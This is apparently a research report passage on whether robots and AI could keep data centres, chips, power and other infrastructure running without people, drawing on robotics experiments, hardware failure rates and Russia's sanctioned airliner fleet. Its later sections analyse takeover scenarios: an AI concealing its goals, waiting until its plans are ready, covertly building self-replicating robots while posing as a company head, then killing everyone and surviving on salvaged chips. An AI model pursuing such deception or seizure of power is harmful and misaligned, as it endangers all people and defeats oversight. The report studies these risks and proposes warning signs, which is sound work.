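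A gearbox assembly test designed by engineers at the chipmaker Analog Devices gives an idea of the work involved in repairing the elbow. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026), a robot must bolt a ring to a motor, slide a central gear onto the shaft, and seat three more gears so that each meshes with both the central gear and the ring. The robot then adds two caps and five more bolts, and the finished gearbox must turn freely. A repaired elbow would also need calibration. If the software has the joint's angle wrong by one degree, a hand 30 centimetres away will be about 5 millimetres out of place, too far to plug in a connector.

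Finally, the robot has to test the repair. A flapping link may run for days before it fails again. Even checking that a plug is fully in its socket can be difficult. In He and colleagues' experiments with cables, the control program treated insertion as finished once the gripper had been open for a set time, which would also happen if the robot had dropped the connector.

Small error rates add up over these stages. A robot that completes each of the six stages 95 per cent of the time completes the whole repair only 74 per cent of the time. To reach 99 per cent overall, it would need to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time at every stage.

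### Robots in data centres

By 2022, Google's data-centre staff had found it very hard to make a robot reseat optical cables reliably. Several groups have since built robots that can do this or similar jobs, at least where the cables are not packed too densely.

Microsoft's first robot has a narrow gripper that slides between cables, gently moves them apart and takes hold of a transceiver without pressing on the fibre. It can pass the transceiver to a second robot, which detaches the cable, inspects both parts, cleans them and puts them back together. The whole process takes a few minutes. Inspecting eight fibres takes less than 30 seconds, which is faster than a well-trained person can do it. If the second robot cannot confirm that a part is clean, it calls for human help.

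Sarantopoulos and colleagues tested a robot that reseats transceivers. Two cameras photograph the port from several positions, and software builds a three-dimensional model of the cables. A search program then finds a path for the gripper that pushes obstructing cables aside only in safe directions. The robot succeeded in 25 of 30 trials (83.3 per cent), with a new arrangement of cables each time. In a simulation of 1,000 scenes, the search program reached the right position 92.6 per cent of the time, but the simulation gave it the exact positions of the cables.

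Most failures occurred at the ends of the switch, where ties gather the cables into thick bundles, so a second attempt would often fail for the same reason. It would raise the success rate from 83.3 per cent to about 97 only if failures were random. All the trials used a single row of cables, but real racks can have several.

He and colleagues tested a slightly longer job, in which a robot arm unplugs a fibre connector, brushes its end on a cleaning pad and plugs it back in. Their best system scored 76 per cent, but this figure averages its success rates at two stages, grasping and insertion. In 48 attempts, it grasped the connector between 42 and 47 times and had 73 successes across both stages. It therefore completed the insertion, and with it the whole job, in only 26 to 31 attempts, or 54 to 65 per cent. All the other ports were empty during the tests.

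More recent experiments use denser equipment. Microsoft's *CRAFT*, the page of a research group with the same name as the cable-routing system, describes a robot removing and replacing every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 servers. The robot feels for the port by measuring the force on the connector. In another experiment, one arm parts the cables with a chopstick-like tool while a second arm inserts a transceiver. The page reports high success rates for inserting connectors but gives no figures.

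Meta has gone further towards everyday use. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarises reporting by Wired, which interviewed current and former workers. Since June 2025, Meta has been testing a pair of two-armed robots from Watney Robotics on cabling at its site in Altoona, Iowa. It is also testing machines from Kinova and ABB, and the jobs being tested include restarting servers, reseating hardware and cutting power to equipment. The Watney robots are still slower than technicians and work under supervision. One worker guessed that a robot that could swap cables successfully, which does not yet exist, could eliminate up to 80 per cent of the work in some roles.

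The division of labour for a failed link now looks roughly like this:

| Step | What robots have done | What technicians still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reseat the transceiver | Succeeded in 25 of 30 trials | Ports behind thick or tangled bundles |
| Clean and inspect | Finished in a few minutes | Parts that fail the robot's inspection |
| Replace the transceiver | Inserted one after a second arm had cleared the way | Unusual designs and awkward positions |
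| Replace the cable | Swapped cables in supervised trials | Lay new fibre through the trays |
| Replace the card or switch | Little so far | Nearly all of it, including heavy lifting above head height |

Hong and colleagues rank automation from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 4, where robots make every repair without supervision. They placed their own robots between Levels 2 and 3, able to do particular tasks with little or no human help, and thought a fully self-maintaining data centre was many years away. The later results show progress at individual tasks, but they don't include a robot that can handle faults throughout a data centre, from first alarm to final test.

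Robots struggle with repairs partly because of how equipment is designed, and designers can change that. Hong and colleagues suggest using fewer transceiver designs and making hardware easier for robots to grip. In conversation with Cotra, Lee says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. An AI that planned its own data centres could design every part to suit the robots that would service it. But the mines, fabs and power lines it relied on would be full of older equipment, which robots would have to repair or replace.

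### Hands, touch and control

Engineers disagree about whether a robot's body or its control is the bigger obstacle. Cotra thinks it is control, as it was for self-driving cars. Lee gives more weight to the body. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Lee notes that robots can dance fairly easily, though dancing is hard for people, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it because that takes exactly the right amount of force.

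In a 2025 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, objected that many companies train humanoids on videos of people at work, which show how hands move but not how hard they press. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people constantly adjust their grip in response to what they feel. Brooks cites an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson in which a person picked up a match and lit it in about seven seconds. With numb fingertips, the person took about four times as long, despite having a healthy hand and brain and still being able to see the match. Brooks also warns that full-sized walking robots are dangerous to stand near, because they use a lot of energy to stay upright and may fall on someone.

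Cotra and Lee's moderator, Collier, mentions a reply to the argument about touch, which is that robots may not need to copy human senses. Cameras can't do everything the human eye does, but self-driving cars add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand could likewise combine a simple pressure sensor with infrared or other sensors.

One way to separate the two explanations is to have a person steer the robot. If the person can do the job this way, the robot's body is good enough for it, and any failures when the robot works alone come from its control. People steered He and colleagues' robot through about 100 demonstrations of each phase of cleaning and re-inserting a connector, so its arm and two-fingered gripper were capable of the job. When the trained program took over, it failed in more than a third of its attempts. It also failed when somebody removed a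 red block from the background, which didn't change what the gripper could do. These failures support Cotra's view.

The same experiments also contain evidence for Lee's view. He and colleagues left the other ports empty partly because their gripper was too clumsy to work among tightly packed connectors, and software cannot change the thickness of its fingers. Sensors also mattered. The robot scored 36 per cent with one camera on its wrist, and 76 per cent when a second camera viewed the whole scene. Measuring force at the wrist helped only during insertion, when the connector touched the port.

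Robots may not need human-like hands for data-centre work. Hong and colleagues say that technicians often cannot fit a finger between the cables, so they pull on the cable instead. For most such tasks, they reject both humanoids and human-like hands in favour of small robots with a gripper for each job. These specialised robots weaken Brooks's objection for repairs that come up thousands of times, but it remains a serious problem for rare repairs. A self-sufficient industry would contain so many kinds of machine that building a special robot for each would greatly add to what the industry had to make and repair.

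### How long humanoids run

General-purpose robots themselves need a lot of servicing, and mechanical breakdowns are a bigger obstacle than short battery life. The Chinese company Unitree says its G1 humanoid runs for about two hours per charge, but UBTech's Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes, so a short battery life need not stop a robot from working through the night.

One of the more detailed records comes from Figure, whose humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for about eleven months. In November 2025, Figure reported that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts and run for more than 1,250 hours (about 52 days of running day and night). People were there to maintain them throughout. The forearm failed most often because it has to fit wiring, electronics and several moving joints into a small space that gets hot.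 Figure redesigned the wrist electronics in its next model.

Humanoid makers seldom publish a mean time between failures. Makers of fixed industrial arms commonly quote tens of thousands of hours, but an arm has only about six joints and is bolted to the floor, so it doesn't fall over. If a humanoid has 40 powered joints, including those in its hands, and each lasts 30,000 hours on average, a joint will fail about every 750 hours, or about once a month if the robot runs continuously.

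A fleet of 1,000 such humanoids would have 32 breakdowns a day. If each repair took ten hours of robot labour, about 13 robots could do all the work. Repairs would therefore take little of the fleet's labour, and the main question is whether robots can do them. At present, a humanoid with a worn elbow goes to a human mechanic or back to the factory. Lee thinks a robot would not be economically viable if its elbow motor wore out within a week and it then had to be sent back.

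### Four abilities called self-repair

Researchers have built many machines that they call self-repairing, but these machines do very different things. Some learn to work around damage. In 2015 Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues reported a six-legged robot that did this. A computer first simulated a huge number of gaits and stored about 13,000 good ones. After the team broke or removed a leg, the robot tried a few of the stored gaits, measured how fast each one carried it, and used the results to choose what to try next. It usually found a way to walk within two minutes. It needed no spare parts, only the results of the earlier simulation. But the robot adapted to the damage without repairing it, and each further injury would leave fewer gaits that worked.

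Other robots replace failed modules with spares, as in the systems that Alattas and colleagues survey. In 2017 Nithin Mathews, Marco Dorigo and colleagues described small wheeled robots that join into a larger body controlled by a single "brain" unit. When a unit stops responding, the others can detach from it and bring in a spare. They can do this even if the brain unit fails, because another unit can take over. Each spare was a complete robot that people had built and charged.

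Self-healing materials close up after a cut. In 2017, Seppe Terryn and colleagues in Brussels reported making soft grippers and artificial muscles from a rubbery polymer whose chemical bonds break and re-form with heat. They cut the parts with a blade, warmed them to about 80 degrees Celsius and let them cool, after which the parts worked nearly as well as before. The repair required a specially made polymer, an outside source of heat and contact between the cut surfaces, since the material cannot replace a missing piece. Such polymers could make robots' skin, seals and soft fingers last longer, but would do little for a burnt-out chip or a worn steel gear.

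The fourth ability is making new parts. In November 2014, a 3D printer on the International Space Station made its first object, a faceplate for its own print head. This showed that a machine could make a spare part for itself far from any factory. But the printer's plastic came from Earth, staff on the ground sent the commands, and astronaut Barry Wilmore had to remove the finished part, which stuck to the tray more firmly than expected. The faceplate was also one of the printer's simplest parts, and the printer could not have made its own motors or circuit boards.

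Making parts is the only one of these four abilities that can keep a machine going once its spares run out. The other three would make the spares last longer.

### Repairs where people cannot go

Engineers already repair machines in orbit and in radioactive buildings without touching them. This work shows how much preparation a remote repair can need.

In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA launched two spacecraft in a mission called Orbital Express. One docked with the other and passed it fuel and a battery, at times with almost no help from the ground. The receiving craft had been built for the purpose, with fittings that the servicing craft could grip, but most satellites have no such fittings. In 2020 a Northrop Grumman servicing craft clamped onto the engine nozzle of Intelsat 901, an ageing satellite that was low on fuel, and took over its steering without refuelling it.

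Unexpected problems are harder to handle from a distance. In 2009 the astronaut Michael Massimino had to open a Hubble Space Telescope instrument that wasn't designed for repair in orbit. Engineers had made a plate to catch more than a hundred tiny screws as he undid them. But a handrail was in the way, and one of its bolts wouldn't turn because the head was stripped. Staff on Earth quickly tested how much force would break a similar handrail, and Massimino then tore off the one on the telescope by hand. A robot with the right tool for every screw could not have removed the handrail unless its controller could think of another method and its arm was strong enough to carry it out.

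The Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor near Oxford that closed in 2023, depended on remote maintenance for decades because its interior was radioactive. Operators in a control room steered a two-armed machine called Mascot, which let them feel the forces on its grippers. They rehearsed jobs in a full-size copy of the reactor's interior and used tools designed for Mascot. Mascot replaced large parts of the reactor's inner wall, but each operation needed a team of people.

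Conditions are worse at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011. In August 2024 the plant's owner, TEPCO, tried to collect a first sample of melted fuel with a long telescopic robot. TEPCO had to stop at once because workers had arranged the pipes that push the robot in the wrong order. The robot's cameras then failed, and workers replaced them. In November the robot brought out less than a gram of an estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris. After years of preparation, TEPCO still needed people nearby to correct mistakes and repair the robot.

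Advanced AI could take over the operators' part of this work by steering the arms, rehearsing repairs in simulation and perhaps finding a new way to free a stuck bolt. It would still need accurate models of the damaged equipment, fittings that a robot can grip, and a second robot to rescue the first if it breaks down.

### Who repairs the repair robots?

Robots that maintain machines need maintenance themselves. Hong and colleagues want to avoid turning data-centre technicians into robot technicians. If every repair robot needed a more capable robot to repair it, the chain of robots would never end, but identical robots can repair one another.

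A group of robots that repair each other can keep running much longer if it has more members. Suppose each robot breaks down every 1,000 hours on average, and any working robot can repair a broken one in ten hours. In a pair, one of the two breaks down about every 500 hours. The chance that the other fails during the ten-hour repair is about 1 in 100, so the pair will last about 500 × 100 = 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, before both are broken at once. Under the same assumptions, three robots would last about 190 years on average. Even a small group could keep itself running for a very long time if breakdowns were independent and spare parts never ran out.

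Identical robots tend to break down for the same reasons. If the grease in every elbow hardens after about 8,000 hours, three robots of the same age will all develop stiff elbows within a few weeks of each other, and a robot with a stiff elbow may be unable to repair another's. Using robots of different ages would spread these failures out. Using different designs would protect the fleet better, but each additional design needs its own spare parts and repair methods. Microsoft's small robots share many parts, which makes them cheaper and easier to repair, but a fault in a shared part could affect all of them.

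Repair robots also depend on tools that they may not be able to repair, such as chargers, fibre-inspection cameras and the instruments that calibrate their joints. If a calibration instrument drifts by half a degree, every robot it calibrates will have the same error and will repair other robots less accurately. The fleet needs a second instrument to detect the drift and a way to restore the first.

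Even if two robots can rebuild each other's elbows perfectly, they still need spare parts, because each rebuild uses up a bearing.

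## How long could machines run if people stopped supplying them?

Machines that lost their human suppliers could keep running on the fuel, spare parts and broken equipment that people had left behind until these ran out. To last longer, an AI would have to get its own mines and factories working before then.

### Would killing everyone be suicide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a highly capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that by killing everyone, the AI would probably doom itself too. Parts of the electricity grid would break, and nobody would be left to make new ones. AI Impacts says the AI's chips would wear out in five to seven years, and the engineers who knew how to make more would be dead.

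AI Impacts considers several objections. A clever enough AI might be able to run the whole supply chain itself, but it couldn't be sure without trying, so it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as people's wouldn't remove the risk, because people find new trades hard to learn. The AI could practise first, but people would notice it making chips or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also force or persuade skilled workers to help until it had learned their jobs, but it would need all the relevant workers to cooperate, and they are scattered around the world.

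An AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts responds that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power, but acknowledges that some danger remains, since some people kill others and then themselves.

The reply about practice is the weakest of these. If companies automate fabs and power stations for profit, as Cotra expects, AI systems will get that practice openly, without arousing suspicion. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI that had taken control could wait until its plans were ready. AI Impacts' argument is therefore strongest against the scenario of a sudden massacre by an AI that still needs people.

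### Two robots and a solar panel

Steven Byrnes, who argues that chipmaking could be much simpler, thinks a capable AI could survive even if all humans were suddenly killed. In an online discussion, a critic had written that robots and solar cells depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Byrnes asked the critic to suppose that everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as John von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it operates remotely.

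In Byrnes's scenario, the robots search nearby houses for graphics chips and solar panels, and each working set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair one another. Byrnes expects them to find hundreds of millions more chips by breaking into data centres. The AI would look after its chips carefully, keeping them cool and free of dust, because it couldn't replace them. Byrnes accepts that it would be a long time before the AI could run a chip industry, but he thinks it would have all the time it needed. He asked what exactly would break within weeks.

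The critic answered that the grid would collapse within days. Byrnes pointed out that the scenario included a solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. Many home solar systems do switch off when the grid fails, but a good electrical engineer, or an AI with the same ability, could get round this with car batteries and wire. The critic had missed the assumption that the AI would be off-grid, and then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

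The concession depends on how much hardware the AI needs. The critic expected the first AI with such abilities to use far more computing power than Byrnes assumed. A 400-watt solar panel averages about 60 watts, counting nights and clouds, so a 700-watt data-centre GPU would need about 12 panels to run continuously. A server with eight such GPUs can draw 10 kilowatts, which would take about 170 panels. Robots could collect that many, but they would have to finish before the AI's existing power ran out.

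Having only two robots also risks an early failure. If each breaks down every 100 hours on average, and the other takes 50 hours to repair it, both will be broken at once after about 250 hours, or ten days. Another participant in the discussion suspected that robots made from salvaged parts would be less reliable and less precise with each generation, while the work wore out the original pair. Starting with thousands of robots would make an early failure much less likely, but someone would first have to collect them, or at least leave them charged and connected to the AI.

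### The first weeks without staff

The critic was probably right about the grid. Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second, and automatic controls can correct only limited mismatches. On 28 April 2025, power stations in Spain and Portugal disconnected one after another, and within seconds nearly all of the mainland in both countries lost power. It took staff until the next morning to restore most of the supply.

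Fuel would be another problem. A coal-fired power station may have weeks of coal in its yard, but the bunkers that feed its boilers hold roughly a day's worth, and people drive the machines that refill them. Gas-fired stations depend on compressors to maintain pipeline pressure. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more between refuellings, but it normally shuts down when it loses its connection to the grid. Hydroelectric dams might keep going longest. Nobody has ever left a large grid without staff, so any estimate of how long one would run is a guess, but days or weeks seems much more likely than years. An AI in control of the switches could cut off other users and keep a dam's output for itself, but it would lose that supply when a storm brought down the power line.

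When the grid fails, a data centre runs on batteries for a few minutes and then on diesel generators, which usually have one to three days of fuel. An AI could make the fuel last longer by switching off most of its servers. At a twentieth of the normal load, 48 hours of fuel might last up to 40 days, though large generators are less efficient at low output.

Cooling can fail much faster. A rack of Nvidia's recent AI chips gives off more than 100 kilowatts of heat, as much as fifty household fan heaters. If coolant stops flowing, the chips have to slow down or switch off within minutes. In July 2022, cooling equipment failed at Google and Oracle data centres in London during a heatwave. Both companies shut down some of their machines, even though they had staff to deal with the fault.

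An AI that relied on ordinary data centres would therefore have at most a few weeks to find another source of power. One already running on solar panels would have much longer.

### How long panels, batteries and chips last

Byrnes assumed that solar panels can work for 30 years, and measurements support this. In 2012 Dirk Jordan and Sarah Kurtz of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory found that panels typically lose about half a per cent of their output a year, which would leave 86 per cent after 30 years. The inverters that convert a panel's current for household use often last only 10 to 15 years. An ordinary car battery lasts three to five years, and a few months without charge can ruin it. The lithium batteries in electric cars last longer, losing around 2 per cent of their capacity a year. An AI could also do without batteries and work only in daylight.

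The evidence on AI chips is less clear. AI Impacts' figure of five to seven years is close to the five or six years over which large cloud companies write off their servers. But owners often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, so these periods don't show when chips break. Byrnes mentions reports of GPUs lasting for decades, but no one has run a modern AI chip for that long, since Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022.

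Measured failure rates vary widely. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model roughly 200 times in 54 days. The training used 16,384 H100s, so this is equivalent to about 8 per cent of the chips failing each year, though some may have worked again after a restart. The failures in Microsoft's undersea experiment correspond to annual rates of about 3 per cent for the servers on land and a third of 1 per cent for those in the capsule.

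George Ostrouchov and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GPU-years of service on Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, and found that the GPUs' reliability depended strongly on how well they shed heat. This supports Byrnes's point that an AI could make its chips last longer by treating them gently. But Titan's operators also had to rework its GPU assemblies and circuit boards three times.

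A computer's chips often outlast its other parts. Mark Neyer, who used to support Google's data-centre hardware, has argued that most people underestimate how often computers break. In a comment on Neyer's *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* (2022), a reader replies that disks, fans and capacitors usually fail before chips do. The reader thinks a data centre could last a decade without maintenance if it kept extra copies of its data and left many disks switched off in reserve. Fans and capacitors are also much easier to make or salvage than processors.

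### How quickly would an AI have to rebuild?

Suppose an AI has 10 million chips and can't make more. If 5 per cent of those still working fail each year, the number left after *t* years is

10,000,000 × 0.95^*t*

After 20 years, about 3.6 million are left. To know whether that is enough, one also has to know how many chips the AI needs to plan the rebuilding and run the robots. If it needs a million, it has to be making new chips before the stock falls that low. The deadline depends heavily on the failure rate:

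| Failures a year | Basis for the rate | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Years until 1 million are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Microsoft's servers on land | 7.4 million | 5.4 million | 76 |
| 5% | Example | 6.0 million | 3.6 million | 45 |
| 8% | Interruptions in Meta's training run | 4.3 million | 1.9 million | 28 |
| 15% | Average life of about six years | 2.0 million | 390,000 | 14 |

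In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, Lee guessed that an AI would need decades to restart the fabs without their staff, which could be too long to meet these deadlines. An AI that took 20 years would finish in time at a failure rate of 5 or 8 per cent, but not at 15 per cent. If it took 40 years, it would finish in time only at 5 per cent or less.

Once the first new chips were made, production would still have to keep up with failures. A small fab making processors for 15,000 GPUs a month would supply 180,000 GPUs a year. If 5 per cent of GPUs failed each year, that would maintain a stock of 3.6 million, the number the AI would have left after 20 years.

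The AI could gain much more time by leaving most of its chips switched off. If it ran a million and stored the other nine million, it would lose 50,000 a year and could replace them from storage for 180 years. Stored electronics also deteriorate, so 180 years is too optimistic, but some chips last for decades on a shelf. In 2002 NASA was searching eBay for Intel 8086 processors, a design from 1978, to keep test equipment for the space shuttle working.

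The table is based on a constant failure rate for chips, but old equipment often starts to fail faster. It also counts each chip separately. If a server needs all eight of its GPUs to run the AI, and each GPU has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 years, only about 340 of the original 1.25 million servers will still have a full set. If robots can move working GPUs between servers, the 3.6 million survivors will fill 450,000 servers.

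Power would be less of a constraint. Ten million GPUs and their servers would use around 13 gigawatts. The world has well over 2 terawatts of solar panels, which produce some 300 gigawatts on average, so the AI would need fewer than one in twenty of them. Robots, lorries and factory machinery are more likely to run out before the chips do, because bearings wear, seals harden and steel rusts. An unused fab would also be decaying while the AI was still collecting solar panels.

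### Airliners cut off from their makers

Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Foreign aircraft, including theirs, carried about 95 per cent of the country's air passengers, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023). More than four years after the invasion, most of the fleet is still flying. Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026) reports that 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines were out of service, about twice the share that experts consider normal. State-controlled Aeroflot and its subsidiaries had grounded a normal share, about 10 per cent, while the other airlines had grounded nearly a third.

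Engines were the first serious problem. Meduza's *Unable to service engines due to sanctions* (2024) reports that by November 2024, 34 of Russia's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were grounded because airlines couldn't get replacement engines. The airline S7 had parked 31 of its 39, although they were only three to seven years old, and planned to save their engines for the next busy season. Sanctions were only part of the cause. The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia's Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2025) explains that the manufacturer had found a defect in the metal of some engine parts, which had to come out early for inspection. A machine's design can matter more than its age. The low-cost airline Pobeda, which flies Boeing 737s, had none of its 42 aircraft grounded in the summer of 2026.

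It is uncertain how much cannibalisation helped. Novaya Gazeta Europe suggested in 2023 that it had probably involved 25 to 30 per cent of Russia's aircraft, but noted that nobody had precise data. The editor of a Russian aviation newsletter told RFE/RL (2023) that airlines everywhere move parts between aircraft. Ukraine's military intelligence service claims that Russia has even dismantled new aircraft for parts, according to Euromaidan Press, but the service has an obvious interest in saying so.

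The benefit of cannibalising machines for parts depends on what breaks. Suppose 100 aircraft have two engines each, and 30 per cent of the engines fail at random. Without swaps, only about 49 aircraft will have two working engines. Mechanics can keep 70 flying by pooling the 140 good engines. Cannibalisation can't raise the number above that, and further engine failures will ground more aircraft.

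Russia has also never stopped importing parts. *Wings Still Clipped?* (Salisbury, 2025), a study of Russian aviation under the embargo, reports that the share of S7's parts coming directly from the United States and Europe fell from 90 per cent to 3. Traders in the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, China and elsewhere supplied parts instead. Couriers routinely carried one type of 11-kilogram navigation unit in passengers' suitcases, usually at about twice the market price. One analyst told Novaya Gazeta Europe that cannibalisation slowed in 2023 as this trade grew.

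Even with these imports, the fleet is shrinking. Philip (2023), in *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts*, reports 467 Airbus and Boeing jets in operation after a year of war, down from 544. Veridica's *The Crisis in Russia's Aviation Industry* reports that officials expected the number of foreign-made aircraft to fall from 738 in 2022 to 319 by 2030, or about 10 per cent a year. New aircraft aren't making up the loss. By Salisbury's count, Russia had added 11 to a fleet of 865 since the war began. If an airliner lasts 25 years, maintaining a fleet that size takes about 35 new ones a year.

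The MC-21, the Russian jet meant to replace Western ones, shows why building new aircraft is so slow. Sanctions forced its maker to replace the foreign engines, the composite wing and other components with Russian versions (Roslyakov 2026, *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline*). Industry insiders told Roslyakov that Russia had avoided a safety crisis but that its fleet would keep shrinking.

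Skilled people have kept the aircraft in service throughout. Pilots and engineers told The Insider that crews often did pre-flight calculations by hand and checked the weather on public websites. In 2022 about 170 Russian aircraft were due for a month-long inspection and 55 for one that requires almost complete disassembly. Re: Russia reports that the country lacked the capacity and expertise for this work, so it turned to Iran, whose mechanics have worked under sanctions for decades. Attempts to have engines repaired there failed, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian airlines face mounting risk after five engine breakdowns*. By October 2026 Russia was asking Vietnam for aircraft with crews and maintenance included, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026).

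Half of Iran's 335 airliners stood idle in 2021 for lack of parts, and the fleet's average age was 28 years. Iran's air force kept some American F-14 fighters flying for more than forty years after the United States stopped supporting them in 1979, using parts stripped from other aircraft, smuggled in or copied in Iran.

An AI that killed everyone would lose the mechanics, the smugglers and the foreign factories at once. But it could strip every machine in the world for parts, and it wouldn't need to meet passenger safety standards. The airliners suggest that a stock of complex machines can stay useful for decades, but only if somebody can diagnose faults, adapt parts and decide which machines to sacrifice.

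### Chipmaking tools under service restrictions

Chinese fabs are a closer comparison, though nobody has cut them off completely. They can't buy ASML's EUV machines, so they make their most advanced chips with its older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. When the Dutch government planned to restrict servicing of the DUV machines, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that they might stop working by 2025 without maintenance and new parts.

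ASML's older DUV machines are still running in China. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes dozens of them as the backbone of the country's most advanced production lines. This doesn't refute the warning, because ASML is still allowed to provide basic maintenance. The rules mainly stop it from making upgrades that would substantially improve the machines. American toolmakers face a stricter rule. Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China* says they aren't allowed to service their most advanced equipment there at all.

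ASML's service revenue gives an idea of how much support its machines use. In the second quarter of 2026, ASML earned €2.76 billion of its €9.33 billion total from maintaining and upgrading installed machines, according to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review*. That figure overstates the cost of keeping the machines running, because part of it paid for better performance. ASML also had staff inside its Chinese customers' fabs, TrendForce noted when reporting on the proposed ban. An AI that inherited such a fab would have to run it without those staff.

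### Would an AI keep people as maintainers?

*Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (Neyer, 2022) argues that, because of these difficulties, an AI's safest choice could be to support the people around it. The paper criticises a mathematical model in which a powerful AI takes resources from everyone else. The model's AI has perfect knowledge of the world, and its resources never decay. A real AI would run on hardware that breaks, and it wouldn't know exactly which parts of the world it depended on. It might dismantle something for materials and discover too late that its power station relied on it.

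People also take few resources to maintain. Neyer calls them "general purpose machines made of dirt, water, and sunlight". They run on about 90 watts, heal and reproduce by themselves, and can both unplug a cable and debug a program. If people already run a global supply chain, Neyer asks, why would an AI risk its survival to replace them with robots made from scarcer materials?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that this was a good argument against "suddenly killing humans" but not against "gradually automating away all humans". People may be the cheapest workers now, but Ngo doesn't expect that to last. Automation would also reduce people's power over the future, which would suit an AI whose goals conflicted with theirs. An AI that needed human workers wouldn't have to treat them well, since many rulers have used slavery to get cheap labour.

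Donald Hobson, another commenter, disputed that people are cheap. They take years to train, need food and protection from radiation, and cause trouble when mistreated. Hobson estimates that the plants that feed them capture sunlight about a tenth as efficiently as solar panels. In one of Hobson's scenarios, an AI poses as the head of a small robotics company, secretly sets up self-replicating robots in a remote place, and only then kills people. The robots could take ten times as long as people to do every job, provided they were reliable and the AI could use them to build up further.

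In the same discussion, Aaro Salosensaari defended part of Neyer's case. He argued that an AI with a slightly wrong model of a chip fab might wreck the economy it depended on, so we shouldn't just assume that a clever AI would solve the problem. Hobson argues that an AI would see this kind of danger and leave existing power stations alone until it had built something better. If so, the risk of breakdown would make the AI wait, but it wouldn't make the AI friendly to people.

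Neyer largely accepted Ngo's point and agreed that an AI might keep people alive only until it could replace them. The later essay still put the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe from advanced AI at 5 per cent, compared with the 15 per cent given by the Future Fund, a charity offering prizes for arguments about such estimates. One reader thought the lower estimate was overconfident because it requires that robots can't maintain infrastructure, that molecular machines are impossible, and that nobody can engineer a creature better at maintenance than a person.

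In reply to Ngo, Neyer suggested that one warning sign would be a sealed, fully automated data centre that takes in only discarded consumer electronics and whose machines repair everything inside it. In 2022, Neyer thought this was a long way off. Such a data centre would demonstrate the main skill that Byrnes's scenario assumes, which is keeping computers running on salvage. It wouldn't show that machines could make new chips, because people would have made all the electronics it consumed.

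The sign could also come too late, because robots might learn the same repairs piecemeal across thousands of ordinary data centres without anyone ever sealing a building. In a later essay, Neyer suggests tracking this progress by measuring how often data centres, long-distance optical networks and power stations need human intervention. Operators could start now. At Meta's rate of interruptions, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 22 GPU faults a day, and its owner could record how many of them robots fixed without help.

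## Why would developers build machines that repair or copy themselves?

Companies automate repair and factory jobs to spend less on upkeep, or to produce more chips, robots and data centres in less time. They rarely say that they want machines to do without people, but each job they automate removes a person their machines depended on, so machines could become independent without anyone intending it. A few people do want independence as a goal in itself, mostly for work in space.

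### What an idle hour costs

Computing power was scarce in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares looking for GPUs early that year to trying to book seats on the last flight out. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, puts the median advertised rent for the newest GPUs at $5.45 an hour in November, up from $2.12 two years before. That group includes a gaming card as well as data-centre chips. Jeong (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports a rent of $6.75 an hour for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, in September. Even the H100, a 2022 design, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

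Suppose a Blackwell GPU earns $6 an hour. American data-centre technicians commonly earn $25 to $50 an hour, so $75 an hour should cover a technician's wages, benefits, training and supervision.

| What stands idle | GPUs | Rent lost per hour | Technician-hours the same money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 1 | $6 | 0.08 |
| One server | 8 | $48 | 0.64 |
| One large rack | 72 | $432 | 5.8 |
| One building at Abilene | 50,000 | $300,000 | 4,000 |

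Software and spare servers can avoid most of the cost of GPU failures during AI training without any robots. A large training run divides one calculation among all its GPUs and stops when one of them fails. If the whole building had to wait for each repair, a robot that saved a few minutes would soon pay for itself. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in the 54 days it spent training Llama 3, or one every three hours, and its 16,384 GPUs would cost $45,000 an hour to rent at October's price for H100s. Yet Meta reported that the run made progress more than 90 per cent of the time and that staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the other restarts. An operator with spare servers can restart on those while the broken one waits for a technician.

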